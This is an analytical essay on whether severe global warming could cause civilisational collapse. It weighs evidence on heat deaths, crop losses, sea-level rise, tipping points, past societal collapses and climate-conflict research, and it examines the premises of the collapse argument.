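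The weakness of these estimates is that they extend past patterns to temperatures few people have experienced. If there is a hard limit to the heat the body can survive, deaths could rise steeply once a heatwave passes it. Matthews and colleagues say they can't rule out such a jump, because large-scale heat has probably not yet reached the level that kills healthy resting adults in the mid-latitudes. For Europe, at least, the projected increase is gradual. *Increasing risk of mass human heat mortality if historical weather patterns recur* finds that the weather of August 2003 would cause 17,800 excess deaths in a week at 1.5 °C of warming and 32,000 at 3 °C.

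### How much harvests would shrink

Researchers estimate crop losses with crop models, which simulate how plants grow in a given climate, and with statistical studies, which compare past harvests with past weather. Both methods project losses for most crops, but they give different estimates of how much farmers can do to prevent them.

*A global dataset for the projected impacts of climate change* pools the results of many crop-model studies. Without adaptation, the median change in yield for each degree of warming is −7.1% for maize, −4.0% for soybean, −3.7% for wheat and −2.3% for rice. Maize does worst partly because it gains little from extra carbon dioxide, which helps the other three grow. The results vary widely, and in a quarter of the wheat simulations yields rise by at least 2.3% per degree. Across all crops and levels of warming, the median loss is 6.2% without adaptation and 1.6%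 with it.

Much of this adaptation consists of planting at different times and switching varieties. Minoli, Jägermeyr and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Global crop yields can be lifted by timely adaptation of growing periods* that these changes could raise end-of-century yields by about 12%, compared with making no changes.

Farmers may not adapt this well in practice. *Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation* (Hultgren et al., 2025) measured how farmers in 12,658 regions had actually responded to local climate and income. It covered six crops that supply two-thirds of the world's crop calories, and found that each degree of warming reduces production by about 550 trillion kilocalories a year. Under high emissions, adaptation and rising incomes offset 23% of the losses in 2050 and 34% at the end of the century.

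Hultgren and colleagues express the loss per degree of warming as 120 kilocalories per person per day, or 4.4% of recommended consumption. A loss of 550 trillion kilocalories a year equals 120 per person per day only if the population is about 12.6 billion, roughly that of SSP3 in 2100. Shared among the 8.3 billion people alive today, the same loss would be about 180 kilocalories per person per day.

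By the end of the century, crop yields under RCP8.5, again the high-emissions scenario, are about 24% lower than they would be without climate change, according to Stanford University's *Climate change cuts global crop yields even when farmers adapt*. This figure corresponds to 4 °C of warming or somewhat more. Rice largely avoids these losses. The biggest losses are in today's major crop-growing regions, such as the American Midwest, where the climate is so favourable that farmers have had little reason to adapt. Solomon Hsiang, a co-author of the study, says Canada, Russia and China would benefit.

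Hultgren and colleagues provide the better evidence about adaptation because they observed it instead of assuming it. But their method can't account for crops that haven't been bred yet, and farmers facing 4 °C of warming would have a stronger motive to adapt than farmers have had so far. A loss of 24% is therefore a reasonable estimate for about 4 °C, and is more likely to be too high than too low if agricultural research continues.

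### Several bad harvests in the same year

Famine depends more on bad years than on averages. If one exporting region has a drought, others can usually make up the shortfall, but not if they all have poor harvests at the same time. Kemp and colleagues cite a study of this risk for maize. In the top four countries, the chance that production falls by more than 10% rises from 7% a year at 2 °C of warming to 86% at 4 °C.

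The United States, Brazil, Argentina and Ukraine account for 87% of the world's maize exports, according to the original study, *Future warming increases probability of globally synchronized maize production shocks* (Tigchelaar and colleagues, 2018). Kemp and colleagues give 87% as the four countries' share of production, but these countries grow only about half of the world's maize. A 10% loss in all four would remove about 5% of world production, enough to raise prices sharply but not to cause worldwide starvation by itself.

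The 86% is also easy to misread as the chance of an unusually bad harvest. Losses would be normal, occurring in six years out of seven, because warming lowers the average harvest and the study measured losses against today's average. It also assumed that farmers keep today's varieties, but at 4 °C the maize belt would have moved or farmers would be growing something else.

The 7% annual chance at 2 °C is more worrying in some ways, because a failure that happens about once in 14 years would come as a surprise. *Increasing risks of multiple breadbasket failure under 1.5 and 2 °C global warming* (Gaupp et al., 2019) also found a growing risk of simultaneous failures for wheat, maize and soybean. The risk for rice fell slightly, so the staples are unlikely to all fail together. The world also stores enough grain for a few months, although China holds more than half of it and might not share.

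None of these studies includes government responses such as export bans, which could turn a 5% shortfall into a much bigger one for countries that import their food.

### Whether there would still be enough to eat

The projected losses are relative to a world without further warming, so they don't mean that harvests will be smaller than today's. Average cereal yields have roughly tripled since 1961. Suppose that without climate change they would keep rising by 1% of today's level each year. By 2100 they would be 74% higher, and a 24% loss would leave them 32% higher:

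1.74 × 0.76 ≈ 1.32

Whether there would be enough food depends on the population. The UN's central projection for 2100 is about 10.2 billion people, 23% more than now, which would leave about 7% more food per person than today. With the 12.6 billion people of SSP3, there would be 13% less food per person than today. If yields stopped improving altogether, a 24% loss would be a disaster with either population.

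Further growth in crop yields is plausible but not guaranteed. *How does climate change affect potential yields of four staple grain crops* treats each crop's best national yield as the level the world average could approach, and most countries are still well below it. But Ortiz-Bobea and colleagues estimated in 2021 that warming had already reduced the growth in farm productivity since 1961 by about 21%.

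Animal feed is a second margin of safety. *Redefining agricultural yields* (Cassidy and colleagues, 2013) found that livestock eat 36% of the calories in the world's crops, and only 12% of those calories become meat, milk and eggs. Feeding animals therefore loses about 32% of all crop calories, or around 3,000 trillion of the study's world total of about 9,500 trillion kilocalories a year.

For comparison, warming from today's 1.4 °C to 4 °C would cost about 1,400 trillion kilocalories a year by Hultgren's estimate:

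(4 − 1.4) × 550 ≈ 1,400

People could make up for all of it by halving the amount of crops they feed to animals. In a shortage, high grain prices would push farmers to feed less of it to cattle. But the poorest people couldn't afford those prices, and they could starve while richer people still ate beef, as has happened in past famines when food was available but unaffordable.

For food shortages to kill a quarter of humanity, trade or government would have to break down on top of the projected decline in yields, or several crops would have to do far worse than either method projects.

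### Rising seas

The IPCC's 2021 report estimated how far the sea would rise for different amounts of warming. The figures for 2100 are relative to 1995–2014, with likely ranges in brackets.

| Global warming | Rise by 2100 | Rise over 2,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 °C | 0.5 m (0.4–0.7) | 2–6 m |
| 3 °C | 0.6 m (0.5–0.8) | 4–10 m |
| 4 °C | 0.7 m (0.6–0.9) | 12–16 m |
| 5 °C | 0.8 m (0.7–1.1) | 19–22 m |

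The IPCC could not rule out a much faster rise in sea level if the Antarctic ice sheet proves unstable. Under SSP5-8.5, where warming passes 4 °C by the end of this century, it considered rises of nearly 2 m by 2100, 5 m by 2150 and more than 15 m by 2300 unlikely but possible.

About a billion people live less than 10 m above the high-tide line, and 230 million less than 1 m above it, according to Kulp and Strauss (2019) in *New elevation data triple estimates of global vulnerability to sea-level rise and coastal flooding*. Around 110 million already live below the high-tide line, many of them behind dikes. Parts of Tokyo sank by more than 4 m during the twentieth century as people extracted groundwater, but the city stayed in place, protected by walls and pumps.

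The number of people displaced by rising seas depends heavily on what countries spend on coastal defences. *Sea-level rise and its possible impacts given a 'beyond 4°C world' in the twenty-first century* (Nicholls and colleagues, 2011) considered rises of 0.5 to 2 m by 2100. Without better protection, the sea would displace between 72 and 187 million people over the century. The upper figure is about 2% of humanity, an average of around two million people a year. With widespread new defences, the number would be very small. Rich cities will probably build them, but many small islands and poor river deltas may not be able to.

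Higher seas will make storm surges, which can kill suddenly, more dangerous. The 1970 cyclone in what is now Bangladesh killed at least 300,000 people. Cyclone Sidr, another very powerful storm, killed far fewer people there in 2007, about 4,000, mainly because the country had built shelters and a warning system. Because the sea rises slowly, people have time to prepare, and a global death toll in the hundreds of millions from flooding is very hard to imagine.

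### The Atlantic circulation and the ice sheets

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing even if warming stops. The most worrying one for food supplies is the collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC), which carries warm water north. Northern Europe would cool while much of the world stayed hot, and the tropical rain belts would shift south, away from parts of West Africa and India. *European Temperature Extremes Under Different AMOC Scenarios* (van Westen and Baatsen, 2025) reports simulations in which a cold spell in London could reach about −20 °C after a collapse, even in a world 2 °C warmer than before industrialisation.

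The *Global Tipping Points Report* of 2023 warned that a collapse combined with global warming could eliminate half of the world's land suitable for wheat and maize. This loss would be much larger than any of the gradual ones above, but it is less certain because the estimate relies on a model of where crops could grow and doesn't account for farmers planting something else. The collapse would probably take several decades to a century, which leaves some time to adapt.

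The IPCC judged in 2021, with medium confidence, that the Atlantic overturning circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100. Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about what happens after that. In *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, Baker and colleagues ran 34 climate models with extreme greenhouse warming or large inflows of fresh water. The circulation weakened but never stopped completely, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface. They considered a collapse this century unlikely.

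Drijfhout and colleagues (2025), in *Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100*, examined model runs that continue beyond 2100. The deep circulation in the northern Atlantic shut down in all nine models under SSP5-8.5, and in some models under medium and low emissions. The disagreement is partly over what counts as a shutdown, since a weak, shallow flow remained in these models too. Either way, Europe would lose most of the heat the current brings. A collapse before 2100 looks unlikely, but this century's emissions could commit the world to one in the next. Nobody has a reliable probability for that.

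Ice sheets have lower thresholds than the Atlantic circulation but respond much more slowly. *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay et al., 2022) puts the thresholds for Greenland and West Antarctica at about 1.5 °C, compared with about 4 °C for the Atlantic circulation. It estimates that West Antarctica would take about 2,000 years to melt, with a minimum of 500, and that Greenland would take at least 1,000. *Warming of +1.5 °C is too high for polar ice sheets* (Stokes et al., 2025) argues that even the warming of recent years, if it persists, would probably raise the sea by several metres over the coming centuries. Losing these ice sheets would eventually change every coastline, but too slowly to kill billions of people within a few decades.

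### Where people could still live and farm

Large habitable areas would remain at 4 to 5 °C of warming. If about 40% of land had at least an hour too hot for young adults, roughly 60% would have none. Matthews and colleagues expect the cooler parts of the mid-latitudes, including much of Europe, to stay mostly below the limit. That 60% also includes high latitudes and mountains, and some of it is too dry, steep or cold for many people to live in. In much of the other 40%, dangerous heat would last for days or weeks each year.

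Kemp and colleagues use an annual average temperature above 29 °C to identify places at risk. Under SSP3-7.0, they project that about 2 billion people would live in such places by 2070, when the world would be 2.8 °C warmer, compared with about 30 million today. The projection is a warning about how far conditions would move from what societies are used to, but 29 °C is not a limit on survival. Khartoum's average is about 30 °C, and millions of people lived there before Sudan's civil war began in 2023.

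Farming would shift towards the poles. Canada and Russia would gain longer growing seasons, although much of their northern land has thin or waterlogged soil. *Widespread land-use change may be caused by adaptation to climate-induced yield reductions* finds that yield changes differ greatly between river basins even when the global average changes smoothly, so some regions could expand production while others gave it up. Clearing forest for new fields would add to emissions.

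There is much less evidence about 6 °C of warming. Vecellio and colleagues only studied warming up to 4 °C, and most crop studies go little further. Extending Hultgren's loss per degree to 6 °C gives a loss of about 2,500 trillion kilocalories a year, still less than the calories now lost in feeding animals. But this probably understates the damage, because yields of crops such as maize fall steeply once temperatures pass about 30 °C. Being outdoors in much of the tropics would be dangerous for months at a time, which would make farming there very difficult even if the crops survived.

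People could still live in cooler regions. Wet-bulb temperatures would exceed Sherwood and Huber's 35 °C limit across wide areas only above about 6 °C of warming, and even then not near the poles. In the early Eocene, when the world was more than 10 °C warmer, forests grew in the Arctic and alligators lived on Ellesmere Island in northern Canada. There would be land to live on and farm at 4 °C, and very probably at 6 °C, but much of it is in countries with few people. Canada and Russia together have about 185 million people, while India and the Indus Valley are expected to have 2.2 billion by 2050.

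## Whether climate shocks have brought down societies before

Whether civilisation survived 4 °C of warming would depend on how societies coped, and both sides of the argument cite history. Droughts and cold spells have helped bring down several farming states, but most of these had other serious troubles at the time, and many of their neighbours survived similar weather. In modern data, unusual heat is linked to somewhat more violence, but poverty and weak government matter far more.

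### Four famous cases

Between about 750 and 950 CE, the Maya abandoned most of the large cities of the southern lowlands, in what are now Guatemala, Belize and southern Mexico. Maya cities held up to 100,000 people, according to *Catastrophic climate change and the collapse of human societies*. In 2018, Nicholas Evans and colleagues estimated from lake sediments in Yucatán that annual rainfall fell by about half during the droughts of this period. In 2025, Daniel James and colleagues analysed a stalagmite from the same region and identified eight droughts of at least three years between 871 and 1021, one of which lasted 13 years. Cities that relied on maize and stored rainwater were vulnerable to such droughts.

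Drought can't be the whole explanation, though. Dos Pilas, a southern capital, fell in a war in 761, more than a century before the first of those eight droughts. Rival kings had been fighting for generations, and farmers had cleared forests and lost soil to erosion. Chichén Itzá, in the drier north, grew while the southern cities emptied. Grist's *Did climate change cause societies to collapse* describes how Maya communities irrigated their fields, captured rainwater and moved to wetter areas. The southern kings lost their power and cities, but the last independent Maya kingdom survived until 1697, and millions of people speak Mayan languages today.

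The collapse at the end of the Bronze Age, around 1200 BCE, covered a wider area. Within about fifty years, the Hittite empire in Anatolia broke up, the palaces of Mycenaean Greece burned, and attackers destroyed the Syrian port of Ugarit. Greeks stopped writing for about four centuries. Sturt Manning and colleagues reported in 2023 that juniper rings from central Anatolia point to three very dry years in a row, around 1198 to 1196 BCE, within a drier period that lasted about 300 years. Granaries that could make up for one failed harvest may not have held enough grain for three.

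The timing of the drought fits the end of the Hittite capital well, but nobody knows exactly when its people left. The empire also faced seaborne raiders, rebellious vassals and rivalry within the royal family. Egypt, Assyria and a branch of the Hittite dynasty at Carchemish survived.

Norse Greenland was tiny by comparison, with perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 people at its peak. Settlers from Iceland arrived around 985 and abandoned the more northerly of their two settlements in the fourteenth century and the other by about 1450. Scholars have blamed the climate for more than a century. In 1914, the oceanographer Otto Pettersson argued that changes in climate, which he attributed to the positions of the Moon and Sun, had shaped the colony's history (Degroot 2022).

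The physical evidence is mixed. Lake sediments from western Greenland suggest that temperatures there fell by about 4 °C in 80 years, starting around 1100. Sediments beside the larger settlement show little cooling but a long drying trend, which would have reduced the hay crop that kept livestock alive in winter. The Norse adapted by eating more seal. Meanwhile, European demand for their walrus ivory declined, and the Black Death struck Norway, their main trading partner. The Inuit, who hunted at sea and kept no cattle, lived through the same climate and stayed. There is no sign of a sudden mass death among the Norse, and the last of them may have sailed away.

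Of the four cases, only the crisis of the seventeenth century was close to global. The Northern Hemisphere was roughly half a degree cooler than in the mid-twentieth century, and the 1640s and 1690s were particularly cold. EuropeNow's *Climate Change, Water, and the Golden Age of the Dutch Republic* outlines the usual argument that cold and extreme rainfall shortened growing seasons, so harvests failed and unrest followed. The Thirty Years' War killed at least four million people in central Europe. In China, the Ming dynasty fell in 1644 after years of drought, and the Qing took Beijing within weeks.

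The worldwide death toll is very uncertain. In *Global Crisis* (2013), the historian Geoffrey Parker suggested that as much as a third of humanity may have died, which would meet even the strict 25% threshold for a global catastrophe. But standard estimates put the world population at about 550 million in both 1600 and 1650, which implies that growth stalled, not that a third of humanity died. Parker's figure and the standard estimates both rest on poor records. Most of the major states of 1600 still existed in 1700, and the Dutch Republic had its golden age during some of the coldest decades. Its merchants stored Baltic grain and sold it at high prices when harvests failed elsewhere.

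In each of these cases rulers and cities fared worse than the population as a whole, and war or lost trade added to the damage. *Catastrophic climate change and the collapse of human societies* likewise concludes that collapse rarely has a single cause. A drought can still bring down a state that would otherwise have survived its wars, though the same drought might have done little to a state at peace.

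### Whether historians look only for failures

Dagomar Degroot of Georgetown University recalls in *Little Ice Age Lessons* that he first treated the Dutch Republic as an exception to the crises of the time. He then began to wonder whether climate historians had systematically ignored stories of resilience.

With the palaeoclimatologist Kevin Anchukaitis and others, he developed the criticism in *Nature*. In *Towards a rigorous understanding of societal responses to climate change*, Degroot, Anchukaitis and colleagues (2021) argued that the field suffers from numerous biases. Researchers often overlook how much a climate shift varied from place to place, and how hard old documents are to interpret. The paper accepts that climate change sometimes destroyed past societies, but uses case studies to identify five ways in which people survived and often thrived:

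- taking advantage of new opportunities
- relying on energy sources that the weather didn't disrupt
- drawing on the resources of trade and empire
- changing political institutions
- migrating, or transforming the society.

Ljungqvist, Seim and Huhtamaa (2021) reviewed 165 studies of climate and society in Europe between about 700 and 1815, and found that the research focused too much on extremely cold periods and crises. Haldon and colleagues (2018) complain that researchers often match a climate shift to a collapse without examining how the society worked. Some standard examples of collapse are also doubtful. An ancient DNA study published in 2024 found no population crash on Easter Island before Europeans arrived, though the island still appears in lists of collapses.

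A good answer to this criticism is that cases of survival are no more representative than cases of failure. To learn how often climate shocks cause collapse, researchers would need to list all the societies that experienced a shock of a given size and count how many failed. Nobody has done this well. Degroot told Grist that it would be rare for a whole society to collapse because of climate change. That may be true, but his case studies can't show how rare it would be.

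The critics' fifth pathway also overlaps with what others call collapse. If drought empties a city and its people become villagers elsewhere, one historian can call it a collapse and another a successful migration. *Navigating polycrisis* goes further and suggests that some collapses were powerful adaptations. Which description fits better depends largely on how many people died, which is unknown for most ancient cases.

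*Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) avoids part of the selection problem by following one region, the American Southwest, for eight centuries. The study compared yearly records of construction with the climate and looked for signs of fragility, such as building activity that took longer to recover after a setback. Pueblo society lost resilience before four of the five major transformations in the record. This supports the idea that the state of a society when a drought arrives matters as much as the drought, although five transformations in one region are a small sample.

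As Degroot and colleagues rightly argue, history doesn't show that societies normally collapse when the climate changes. But some have collapsed, and that is enough to make collapse worth considering when assessing an extreme risk.

### Temperature and conflict since 1950

Modern records allow a better test, because they include peaceful years as well as violent ones. Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2013), in *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict*, pooled 60 studies of everything from assault to civil war. Most of the studies fit some version of this equation:

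conflict = β × climate + μ + θ + ε

Each place has its own constant μ, which absorbs lasting differences such as history and institutions. Each period has a constant θ, which absorbs changes that affect every place, such as a world recession. The term ε is whatever remains. The estimate of β therefore comes from comparing a place with itself in hotter and cooler years. Comparing Nigeria with Norway would be misleading because they differ in far more than temperature.

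To combine the studies, Hsiang and colleagues measured climate in standard deviations, which reflect how much a place's climate normally varies over time. They found that a shift of one standard deviation towards warmer temperatures or more extreme rainfall raised conflict between groups by 11.1% on average and violence between individuals by 2.3%. For temperature alone, the effect on group conflict was 13.2%. All 27 modern estimates for temperature linked warming to more conflict. Hsiang and colleagues expected almost all inhabited places to warm by at least two standard deviations by 2050, and some tropical regions by more than four.

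Buhaug, Nordkvelle and 24 colleagues (2014) raised three objections in *One effect to rule them all*. The studies weren't independent, since 19 of the 22 on modern group conflict included African countries, often in the same years. They covered land grabs, riots and civil wars, which may have different causes. The analysis also used only one climate variable from each study, in many cases the one with the strongest effect. When Buhaug and colleagues repeated the calculation for civil conflict with all the main climate variables, the effect fell to 3.5% and was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

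In *Reconciling Climate-Conflict Meta-Analyses*, Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2014) argued that the critics had made coding errors and misclassified studies, and that correcting these mistakes restored the original result. In *Climate and Conflict*, Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2015) still put the effect of temperature on group conflict at 11.3%. The three researchers and Joel Ferguson later repeated the exercise with far more studies. In *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict*, Burke, Ferguson and colleagues (2025) report a median effect of 5%, and say that effects are about half as large as they used to find.

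| Analysis | Evidence used | Extra group conflict per standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hsiang and colleagues, 2013 | 21 studies of group conflict | 11.1% (median 13.6%) |
| Buhaug and colleagues, 2014 | civil conflict only | 3.5% (could be zero) |
| Burke and colleagues, 2015 | 55 studies of all kinds | 11.3% (temperature only) |
| Burke and colleagues, 2025 | 47 studies of group conflict | 5% (median) |

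Even 5% may be too high as an average. IGC's *Does climate change cause conflict* gives the new estimate as about 2.5%. *Climate change and conflict*, by Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, projects 4.9 to 9.8% more group conflict by 2050. That agrees with the lower estimate, since it works out to about 2.45% for each of two to four standard deviations. The 5% and 2.5% figures probably differ because one is a median and the other gives more weight to precise studies.

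Suppose a country has a 5% chance of civil war in a given year and warms by four standard deviations. A relative increase of 13.2% per standard deviation would raise that chance to about 7.6%, while one of 2.45% would raise it to about 5.5%. Either increase would mean many more deaths if it applied to dozens of countries, but neither resembles a general breakdown of order.

*Sampling bias in climate–conflict research* (Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives a further reason for caution. It found that researchers mention countries with more than 1,000 battle deaths almost three times as often as other countries, and never discuss 11 of the 20 countries most exposed to climate change or most at risk from it. Hsiang, quoted in New Security Beat, replied that the paper insinuated "some kind of bias boogeyman" without showing that anyone had made an error. The paper's criticism applies best to studies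 of one or a few countries, because large statistical studies include many peaceful observations. But it helps explain why climate and war seem so closely tied in public debate.

In *A Multilevel Bayesian Approach to Climate-Fueled Migration and Conflict*, Palandri, Concha Larrauri and colleagues reanalysed the effect of unusual temperatures on conflict in Somalia. The standard equation handles counts of rare events poorly and assumes that heat has the same effect in every region. When they addressed both problems, the overall effect disappeared. Heat was associated with more conflict in a few southern regions, and with less conflict or no clear change elsewhere.

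The evidence still best supports a small average effect on group conflict. But these studies all measure responses to ordinary variations in weather, and a permanent change could have a larger effect if damage accumulates or a smaller one if people adjust. Burke and colleagues find that estimated effects tend to be larger over longer periods, which suggests that people don't adapt automatically.

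### What a panel of experts concluded

For *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019) interviewed eleven leading researchers for six to eight hours each, then brought them together for two days. The panel included Halvard Buhaug and Marshall Burke, who had taken opposite sides in the statistical dispute. It considered only organised armed conflict within countries, so its findings do not cover war between nuclear powers.

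The experts' best estimates were that climate had influenced between 3 and 20% of conflict risk over the past century. They ranked it low on a list of 16 causes, well behind poverty, weak states, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence. They also considered its influence the most uncertain of the 16.

On average, the experts thought climate had substantially raised the risk in 5% of conflicts so far. They put the probability of a substantial increase at 13% in a world 2 °C warmer and 26% at 4 °C, though individual estimates for 4 °C ranged from 10% to 50%. These figures assume today's societies, with no further development. In a blog post, panel member Cullen Hendrix described the result as a five-fold increase under the "business-as-usual" 4-degree scenario (Hendrix 2019). This is roughly the ratio of 26% to 5% and does not mean five times as many wars. Warming of 4 °C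 is also well above what current policies are likely to produce this century.

In *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage*, the geographer Mike Hulme objects that the study is unclear about whether climate or climate change is responsible for conflict. This is a fair criticism of how people quote the 3 to 20%. Droughts caused conflict long before anyone burned coal on a large scale, so only part of that share can be due to human emissions.

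### The drought before Syria's civil war

Syria had a severe drought in the years before its civil war began in 2011. In 2015 Colin Kelley and colleagues argued that human influence had made a three-year drought as severe as this one two to three times as likely. By their account, failed harvests drove up to 1.5 million people from the countryside to the edges of cities, where crowding and unemployment added to the unrest.

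Jan Selby and colleagues disputed every step of this argument in 2017. They thought the drought had displaced far fewer people, perhaps 40,000 to 60,000 families, and pointed out that the government had cut fuel and fertiliser subsidies around the same time. They also found little evidence that these migrants had played a leading part in the early protests. The protests began in the southern city of Daraa after police arrested and tortured boys for writing graffiti, weeks after uprisings had toppled the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt. Kelley and colleagues replied that they had only ever called the drought a contributing factor.

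Adams and colleagues note that the same drought affected Jordan and Lebanon, where no large-scale violence broke out, and that few researchers have studied why. This is useful evidence that drought alone wasn't enough to cause the violence in Syria, but the comparison is limited because Syria's north-east depended much more on growing grain than either neighbour did, and Syria had a more repressive government.

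The share of the war that can be put down to emissions is smaller than the share put down to drought. If warming doubled or tripled the chance of the drought, it accounts for between a half and two-thirds of that chance. Suppose, generously, that drought accounted for a fifth of the risk of war. Human-caused warming would then account for 10 to 13%:

0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10

0.20 × 0.67 ≈ 0.13

The drought probably made Syria's situation worse, but there is no good evidence that it caused the war. The war killed more than half a million people and drove over half the population from their homes. Even so, it killed less than 0.01% of the world's population, and the fighting didn't spread through the region as it would have to in a global collapse.

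### How far the past resembles the present

Future warming will be unlike anything farming societies have experienced. The cooling of the seventeenth century was about half a degree, and the world now warms by that much in about two decades. Some past shocks were larger locally, such as the halving of rainfall in Yucatán, but people could often move somewhere with better weather. Past societies therefore do not show how people would cope with a rapid change that affects every region at once.

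The closest thing to a sudden global climate shock is the 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia. *Bucking the trend* reports that it was followed by food shortages on three continents, outbreaks of cholera and typhus, political unrest and large-scale migration. No major state fell, but the cooling lasted only a few years, so governments did not have to cope with a permanently different climate.

Modern societies are also much less vulnerable to famine. In the four historical cases, most people farmed, moving grain overland was expensive, and a ruler who couldn't collect taxes after a bad harvest couldn't pay an army. Agriculture now makes up about 4% of the world economy, and a country with money can replace a lost harvest with imports. Hsiang and colleagues counter that past societies that collapsed were about as developed as many poor countries are today, but that comparison leaves out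 foreign aid, vaccines and world grain markets. They acknowledge that all the collapses they reviewed happened before the twentieth century.

There is direct evidence that wealth and good policy weaken the link between weather and violence. Burke and colleagues find that high temperatures have a far smaller effect on conflict in richer African countries. In India, rainfall had less effect on a long-running rebellion once the government guaranteed rural jobs, and in Indonesia irrigation reduced the violence that followed poor rains. In China between 1470 and 1900, droughts led to fewer peasant revolts once farmers had adopted the drought-resistant sweet potato. The protection can fade. Cash payments in Mexico reduced the effect of heat on murders, but the effect returned to its original level within five years.

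Some of the defences that helped past societies cope with climate shocks are weaker now. *Social science perspectives on drivers of and responses to global climate change* finds that societies which adapted well tended to have stored food, varied diets, wide social networks and the freedom to move. Heavy reliance on fixed works such as irrigation often trapped people in places that no longer suited them. Migration was perhaps the most common response. Today billions of people live in cities with expensive infrastructure, and borders would stop many of them from moving to the cooler countries where farming conditions will improve.

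Trade can spread a shock as well as soften it. In the late thirteenth century BCE, an Egyptian pharaoh recorded sending grain by ship to keep the Hittites alive. Such shipments may have delayed their collapse, but they left the empire dependent on sea routes that raiders could cut. Modern trade has a similar weakness. After a heatwave ruined its harvest in 2010, Russia banned grain exports, and the world price of wheat roughly doubled within a year. Egypt, the largest importer, had an uprising in January 2011. High bread prices may have contributed, though many other wheat importers had no uprising.

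*Goliath's Curse* (2025), by *Climate Endgame*'s lead author Luke Kemp, weighs these differences in a history of collapse that draws on more than 400 societies over 5,000 years. Kemp argues that states built on domination become fragile as inequality grows, and that climate shocks then help to bring them down. In his account, ordinary people were often better off afterwards. They paid less tax and ate better, and skeletons show that people grew taller after the fall of Rome. The idea is older than the book. *What's Next for Histories of Climate Change*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, describes critics who asked why historians of collapse always took the viewpoint of elites, when much of the population may have welcomed the end of an oppressive order.

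Kemp doesn't think collapse would benefit ordinary people today, as he claims it did in the past. A modern collapse could be global, most people no longer know how to grow their own food, and failing states might have nuclear weapons. This is the stronger part of his argument because it follows from plain facts about modern life. His claim about the past is weaker, since the taller skeletons used as evidence belong to people who survived or were born later. A theory fitted to hundreds of societies also depends on many judgements about what counts as a collapse and what caused it. If Kemp is right about how much people now depend on modern society, a drought is less likely to bring down a modern society than it was the Maya or the Hittites, but a collapse would kill a much larger share of the population.

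## The argument that warming could cause global collapse

The direct effects of 4 °C of warming would probably kill millions of people a year, but not a quarter of humanity. In modern times, climate shocks have at most helped to bring down single states. The case for taking global collapse seriously therefore depends on chain reactions, such as a harvest failure that leads to export bans, or a regional crisis that ends in nuclear war. The argument has five steps:

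1. Warming of 3 °C or more is possible.
2. That much warming would cause severe shocks in several regions at about the same time.
3. The shocks would spread to other countries through food trade, finance, migration and conflict.
4. The damage would build up faster than societies could recover from it.
5. Global collapse therefore has a non-negligible probability.

The argument combines parts of *Climate Endgame* (2022), in which Kemp and colleagues called for research on catastrophic warming, and *Climate change and the threat to civilization*, an opinion article by Steel, DesRoches and Mintz-Woo (2022). Nobody has published the argument in quite this form.

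Kemp and colleagues give four reasons for concern. Climate change contributed to the fall of past societies and to all five great mass extinctions. It could trigger other disasters, such as wars and epidemics. It could strain many systems until they fail at the same time, as banks did in the 2007–08 financial crisis. And it could leave humanity less able to recover from another catastrophe.

The mass extinctions are the weakest evidence for collapse, because they mostly took place over thousands of years and are a poor guide to whether governments would fall. In *Climate Change & Longtermism*, the fullest case against climate-driven collapse, Halstead (2022) also finds no link between rapid warming and ecological disaster in the past 145 million years.

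### Local collapse, a broken world and global collapse

Steel and colleagues describe three scenarios of increasing severity. The last column of the table gives the level of warming at which the same three philosophers, in *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change*, consider each scenario a serious concern.

| Scenario | What happens | Warming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local collapse | Vulnerable places collapse while the rest of the world mostly adapts | about 2 °C, or less for some places |
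| Broken world | Many cities and some countries collapse, and the surviving states are short of food and water | above 3 °C |
| Global collapse | People abandon virtually all large cities, no functioning states remain and the world's population falls significantly | about 4 °C |

Steel and colleagues think global collapse would probably develop from a broken world, as further climate damage caused already weak states to collapse. This could take a century or more. Such a slow process makes the scenario easier to believe, because no single event has to bring down every government, but it also gives the survivors decades to respond.

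The 4 °C threshold rests on expert judgement. For example, the climate scientist Kevin Anderson wrote of a widespread view that a 4 °C world is incompatible with an organised global community, and the World Bank report *Turn Down the Heat* warned that institutions needed for adaptation might fail at 4 °C. Neither source calculates when states would collapse, so 4 °C is a rough marker at best.

Steel and colleagues also group the possible causes of collapse into three types. Climate damage might destroy farming or water supplies directly. Food shortages might cause political conflict, which would make countries worse at adapting and lead them to ban exports or go to war. Or warming might weaken the world until an unrelated shock, such as a pandemic, caused collapse. Since past societies seldom collapsed from climate damage alone, the case depends mostly on conflict and unrelated shocks. Steel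 and colleagues admit that any account of how local collapses could become global is "inevitably somewhat speculative".

### Whether the world could warm by 3 °C or more

The first premise is sound. Under current policies, the chance of passing 3 °C by 2100 is between one in four and one in two, but most of the argument is about higher temperatures.

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, objected to SSP3-7.0, the scenario behind Kemp and colleagues' maps. It describes a world that has no climate policy and still relies heavily on coal in 2100, and they considered such a world implausible. They preferred SSP2-4.5 as a high-end case, with a very likely warming range of 2.1 to 3.5 °C.

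Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, accepted that emissions as high as SSP3-7.0 look unlikely. But they argued that the world could still reach the same temperatures if the climate responded more strongly than expected or if people kept emitting for longer.

Both sides are partly right. In line with Burgess and colleagues' argument, the 2026 scenarios no longer include the highest emissions, which their designers consider implausible. But very high temperatures are still possible with lower emissions, especially after 2100. SSP2-4.5 also now looks more like a central case than a high-end one, because warming reaches 2.9 °C in 2100 under Medium, the new scenario for current policies.

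Kemp and colleagues overstate the probability that climate sensitivity is above 4.5 °C, which they put at 18%. The IPCC's likely range ends at 4 °C. If the remaining probability is split evenly above and below that range, at most 17% lies above 4 °C, and less than that lies above 4.5 °C.

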